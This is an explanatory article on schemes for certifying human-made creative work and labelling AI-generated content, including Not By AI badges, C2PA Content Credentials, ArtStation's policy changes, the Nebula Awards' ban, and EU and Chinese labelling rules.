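Not By AI offers badges for almost any kind of work, including paintings, podcasts and songs. Creators can use them if they estimate that people made at least 90% of the content, according to Not By AI's *Your AI-free Content Deserves a Badge*. Non-commercial use is free, and commercial use requires a subscription. In Dragovic's *Championing Authenticity in the AI Era*, founder Allen Hsu says that free users make a pledge, while paying users upload evidence such as hand-drawn drafts or Photoshop layers. The company shows this evidence to the public but doesn't vet the content.

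The 90% rule also allows more AI than the badge's name suggests. If an author applies the rule by word count, a chatbot could write 9,000 words of a 90,000-word novel, perhaps including the ending. The badge is best understood as a statement of support, since Not By AI says it is for people who want to promote human work, not for people looking for evidence of it, and that users are accountable for following the rule.

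Paying for a human-made badge doesn't make an author's promise more reliable. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a seal that costs authors $50 a year and relies on their pledge not to use AI-generated content. The same article describes a cover artist who falsely swore that the art for the book *Bob the Wizard* was not AI-assisted.

Film and television makers have started to use their credits to say that humans made their work. *Pluribus*, a 2025 series by *Breaking Bad* creator Vince Gilligan, ends with the line "This show was made by humans". The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan includes "This show was made by humans" disclaimer* reports that Gilligan has called AI a "plagiarism machine". Slashdot's *'Breaking Bad' Creator Hates AI* reports that the line appears just below a note about animal safety.

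Nobody independently checks the "Made by humans" credit. American Humane, the charity behind the phrase "No Animals Were Harmed", sends people to observe film sets, but nobody watches the computers of a visual effects team. The credit is also vague, because people who used AI for a few backgrounds could still say that they made the show. The 2024 horror film *Heretic* used a more precise credit, stating that its makers had used no generative AI. Such credits are still somewhat credible without an inspector, because a false one could damage a well-known director's reputation.

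### A signed file, from creation to display

Content Credentials are a record of a picture's history, stored in the image file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the technical standard for them, which anyone can use for free. The standard doesn't limit how much AI a creator uses.

Suppose an illustrator paints a lighthouse in a program that supports the standard, then has the program's AI tool add the clouds. The program records that the picture began as a blank canvas, that the user painted on it, and that a generative model produced part of it. When the illustrator exports the picture, the program calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would be different if anyone changed the image. It puts the hash and the records in a package called a manifest and signs it with a secret key. A certificate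 identifies the signer, usually the software company rather than the artist.

The illustrator sends the file to a magazine. A designer crops the picture in another program, which signs a new manifest and keeps the old one inside it. The magazine's website recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the latest manifest, and checks the certificate against a list of trusted signers. If both checks pass, the site shows a small "CR" icon. A reader who clicks it can see that AI contributed to the picture and that somebody cropped it later.

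The signature makes it hard to alter the record unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that a person made the creative choices. If the illustrator had copied an AI-generated lighthouse by hand, neither the record nor a time-lapse would show it. A camera can also sign a real photograph of a printed AI image. The signing itself can also fail. In 2025, a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture the camera hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates for that model.

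Credentials are also easy to lose. Many websites remove them when compressing an uploaded picture, and screenshots don't include them. Some companies add an invisible watermark that can be used to find a stored copy of the credentials, but this helps only if the website or viewer checks for it. A picture without credentials could therefore be a hand-drawn original, a generated image or a copy of either. The system is even less useful for prose, since copying a paragraph into an email leaves the credentials behind.

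Leica, Sony and Nikon have built Content Credentials into cameras, and OpenAI attaches them to images from ChatGPT. The credentials can identify an AI image if the user leaves them attached, but a user who wants to hide the image's origin can take a screenshot, which doesn't keep them.

| Scheme | AI use it allows | What backs the claim | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | A trivial amount of text | Signed licence, identity check, threat of legal action | Free for members, $10 per title for others |
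| Human Authored (UK) | Spelling, research, brainstorming | Signed declaration | Free |
| Books By People | Spelling and formatting | Sample books and a review of editorial practice | Annual fee for publishers |
| Not By AI | Up to about 10% of the content | A pledge, or uploaded drafts from paying users | Free for non-commercial use |
| *Pluribus* credit | Not defined | The makers' reputation | Free |
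| Content Credentials | Any amount | Signed record of the file's history | Free standard |

### ArtStation and the artists who wanted a ban

In December 2022, thousands of artists posted the same protest image on ArtStation, a website where illustrators and game artists show their portfolios to employers. They objected to AI pictures appearing beside their work and to companies training models on that work. "This is a professional portfolio site where people come to hire humans," one of them said in 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images*.

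ArtStation took down protest images and published an FAQ, which annoyed artists further. It said it didn't want site terms that "stifle AI research and commercialization", according to Kotaku's *ArtStation Responds To AI Controversy, Makes Things Worse* (2022). It then introduced a "NoAI" tag that forbids AI companies to train on a picture, but artists had to switch it on themselves. A month earlier, its rival DeviantArt had made a similar setting the default (*UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets*, 2022).

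ArtStation continued to allow AI pictures. Its *NoAI Tagging on Projects* encouraged users to be open about how they worked, and from February 2023 visitors could hide pictures made with AI. Such a filter misses any AI picture that its maker hasn't tagged. Sellers in the site's shop could at first choose whether to mark AI products, according to ArtStation's *AI Filters*. Marking them later became compulsory.

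ArtStation changed its position on AI soon after it was acquired by KitBash, which sells material for 3D artists. Epic Games announced the acquisition on 10 August 2026 (Epic Games' *Kitbash Acquires ArtStation and Sketchfab* (2026)). By early September, ArtStation had applied the NoAI tag to every old and new project unless the artist switched it off. It had also begun working with the internet company Cloudflare to block programs that collect pictures for AI training. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that ArtStation admitted its label and filters had not stopped AI images from crowding out other work, and promised better tools without giving a date.

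These measures address the complaint about training much better than the one about AI pictures on the site. Blocking programs that collect images is better than using a tag they can ignore. But the NoAI tag covers what others may do with a picture and doesn't show how it was made. Since the tag now applies to every project by default, an AI-generated portfolio can carry it too.

Foley (2026), in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, reports that ArtStation did not directly answer artists who asked why it didn't ban AI art. The site may have avoided a ban because it would be hard to enforce. Most ready-made image detectors are poor, and Reddit moderators have wrongly banned a painter for using AI. ArtStation would also have to decide how to treat work that is only partly AI-generated, such as a hand-painted dragon with an AI-generated sky.

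Those problems don't rule out a ban. Fur Affinity, a site for art of animal characters, prohibits AI-generated content, including work derived from it. A ban could remove accounts that openly post hundreds of generated pictures, even if it missed people who carefully hide their use of AI. ArtStation could also require artists to tag AI-generated pictures in their portfolios, as it already does in its shop. Adobe requires a similar disclosure from people who sell illustrations through its stock-image library.

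### A prize that disqualifies authors who disclose

The Nebula Awards, for science fiction and fantasy, have one of the strictest rules on AI in writing. In December 2025, the association of writers that runs them announced that a work written entirely by a language model could not compete. Authors who had used a model for part of a work would disclose it and let the voters decide. Many writers were furious, and the association quickly apologised and replaced the rule. A work written even partly by a language model is now ineligible. Nominees must also say whether they used one at any point in writing the work, and the association disqualifies those who did.

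The wording leaves some cases unclear, because word processors and search engines now include language models. A novelist who accepted corrections from an AI grammar checker could qualify for the Guild's mark but be unsure whether the book is eligible for a Nebula.

The art show at San Diego's Comic-Con also moved from a partial restriction to a ban. Its earlier rules barred artists from selling AI-generated works, and an organiser told one artist that the aim was to discourage submissions. After artists complained in January 2026, the show banned AI art completely, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. In both cases, the artists or writers the organisers depended on rejected an initial compromise.

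### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers labels and applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving AI generators already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output, and lawmakers then negotiated over a shorter delay. Older generators may therefore have a later deadline than those launched after August 2026.

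Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a way that software can read. The rule applies to text, pictures, sound and video, but exempts tools that only help with standard editing. A watermark or a signed record could serve this purpose, and readers and viewers may not be able to see it.

Visible labels are required in far fewer cases. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, which are pictures, recordings or videos that resemble real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or fictional work, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. AI-generated text needs a label only if it informs the public about matters of public interest, and it is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A publisher could therefore sell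 a romance novel written by a chatbot in Paris without telling buyers, and an illustrator could do the same with an AI-generated picture of a dragon.

China goes further by requiring both visible labels and hidden file marks on AI-generated content, under rules in force since September 2025. People who post such content have to declare it, and platforms have to check files for the hidden marks. If a platform finds no mark but detects other traces of AI, it has to tell viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated. These rules make it harder to hide the use of AI, but a detector's mistake can put a public warning on a human artist's picture.

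### Doubt about unlabelled work

The Authors Guild agrees with critics who think AI books should be the ones labeled, and has campaigned for laws requiring this. Until such laws pass, it offers human authors a mark to distinguish their books. This could lead readers to suspect that any book without a mark was written by AI, including books by authors who have never heard of the scheme or don't want to send identity documents to people they don't know.

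The more human authors use a mark, the more reasonable it is to suspect books without one. Suppose people wrote 80 of 100 new novels, AI wrote the other 20, and nobody lies about it. If four human authors use the mark, 20 of the 96 unmarked novels are AI-written, or 21%, barely more than before. If 60 use it, the share rises to 20 of 40, and a reader has good reason to wonder about each unmarked novel. With only about 5,000 certified titles in March 2026, the Guild's mark is much closer to the first case. It would become unfair to human authors without it only if many others adopted it, so it matters that the scheme stays cheap and simple.

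Labels on AI work could lead readers to trust unlabelled work more. If 20 of 100 novels were AI-written and a platform labelled 15 of them, only five of the 85 unlabelled novels, or about 6%, would be AI-written. Readers could then also place more trust in the five AI novels the platform missed.

*Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared creators' behaviour on a digital art platform before and after two rule changes. When the platform required creators to disclose AI use, fewer of them avoided the label. When it later began labelling pictures automatically, using information in their files, avoidance rose again, apparently because creators learned what triggered the label. Unlabelled works then attracted more attention and sold better. This is early research on one platform, and the comparison may also reflect other changes during the same weeks, but the results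 suggest that automatic labelling can benefit creators who know how to remove the label.

### How much AI help should disqualify a work

All the book schemes allow spell-checking, but they differ on whether AI may supply ideas. If a chatbot suggests the plot of a mystery and the author writes every sentence, the British logo's exception for brainstorming may well cover the book. Books By People would probably reject it, because it requires structure, voice and character development to come from the author, according to Rare Book Monthly.

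The Authors Guild has moved towards the stricter view. In an earlier version of its *Human Authored Usage Guidelines*, the Guild said that brainstorming and outlining with AI did not disqualify a book. It has since removed that sentence and refers authors to its FAQ, where it accepts such help only "at a very high level". Developing characters or plot with AI now goes against the "spirit" of the mark, even if no AI text appears in the book. But the formal definition still covers only the text, so an author who developed a plot with AI may not have broken the agreement.

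For pictures and music, Auerbach's *Made by Humans* distinguishes tools that carry out a person's intention from systems that originate or substantially transform the creative content. This distinction allows a brush that imitates watercolour but excludes AI-generated clouds behind a painted lighthouse.

A rule that humans must write the text is the easiest to apply, because drafts and detectors can provide some evidence of who wrote it. A rule that the ideas must also be human is closer to what many readers care about, but almost nobody can check it. A scheme could certify only the text and ask authors to state separately where the plot came from. Someone who reads mysteries for the twist could then find out whether a human came up with it, as long as the author was honest.

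### When honesty costs more than silence

Authors who disclose AI use already risk slightly lower ratings, and the Nebula rule adds the much larger penalty of disqualification, even for a nominee who only asked a chatbot about sentence rhythm. A nominee who had a chatbot write a chapter and hides it stays eligible unless somebody finds out. Voters can't tell which finalists are lying, since all of them say they used no AI.

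The association could reply that a prize for human writing can't reward work that breaks its central rule, however honest the author is. That is a good reason to disqualify the chapter, but a weaker one to treat a question about rhythm the same way, because authors learn to hide small uses of AI when the response is harsh.

Organisers can reduce this problem by asking specific questions, such as whether AI wrote any sentences in the final text, and by saying in advance which answers disqualify a work. They can also punish lying more harshly than disclosure, for instance with a ten-year ban for authors who lie about using AI and a one-year ban for those who admit it. Amazon keeps disclosures private, so authors don't lose readers by answering truthfully, but readers don't learn which books used AI.
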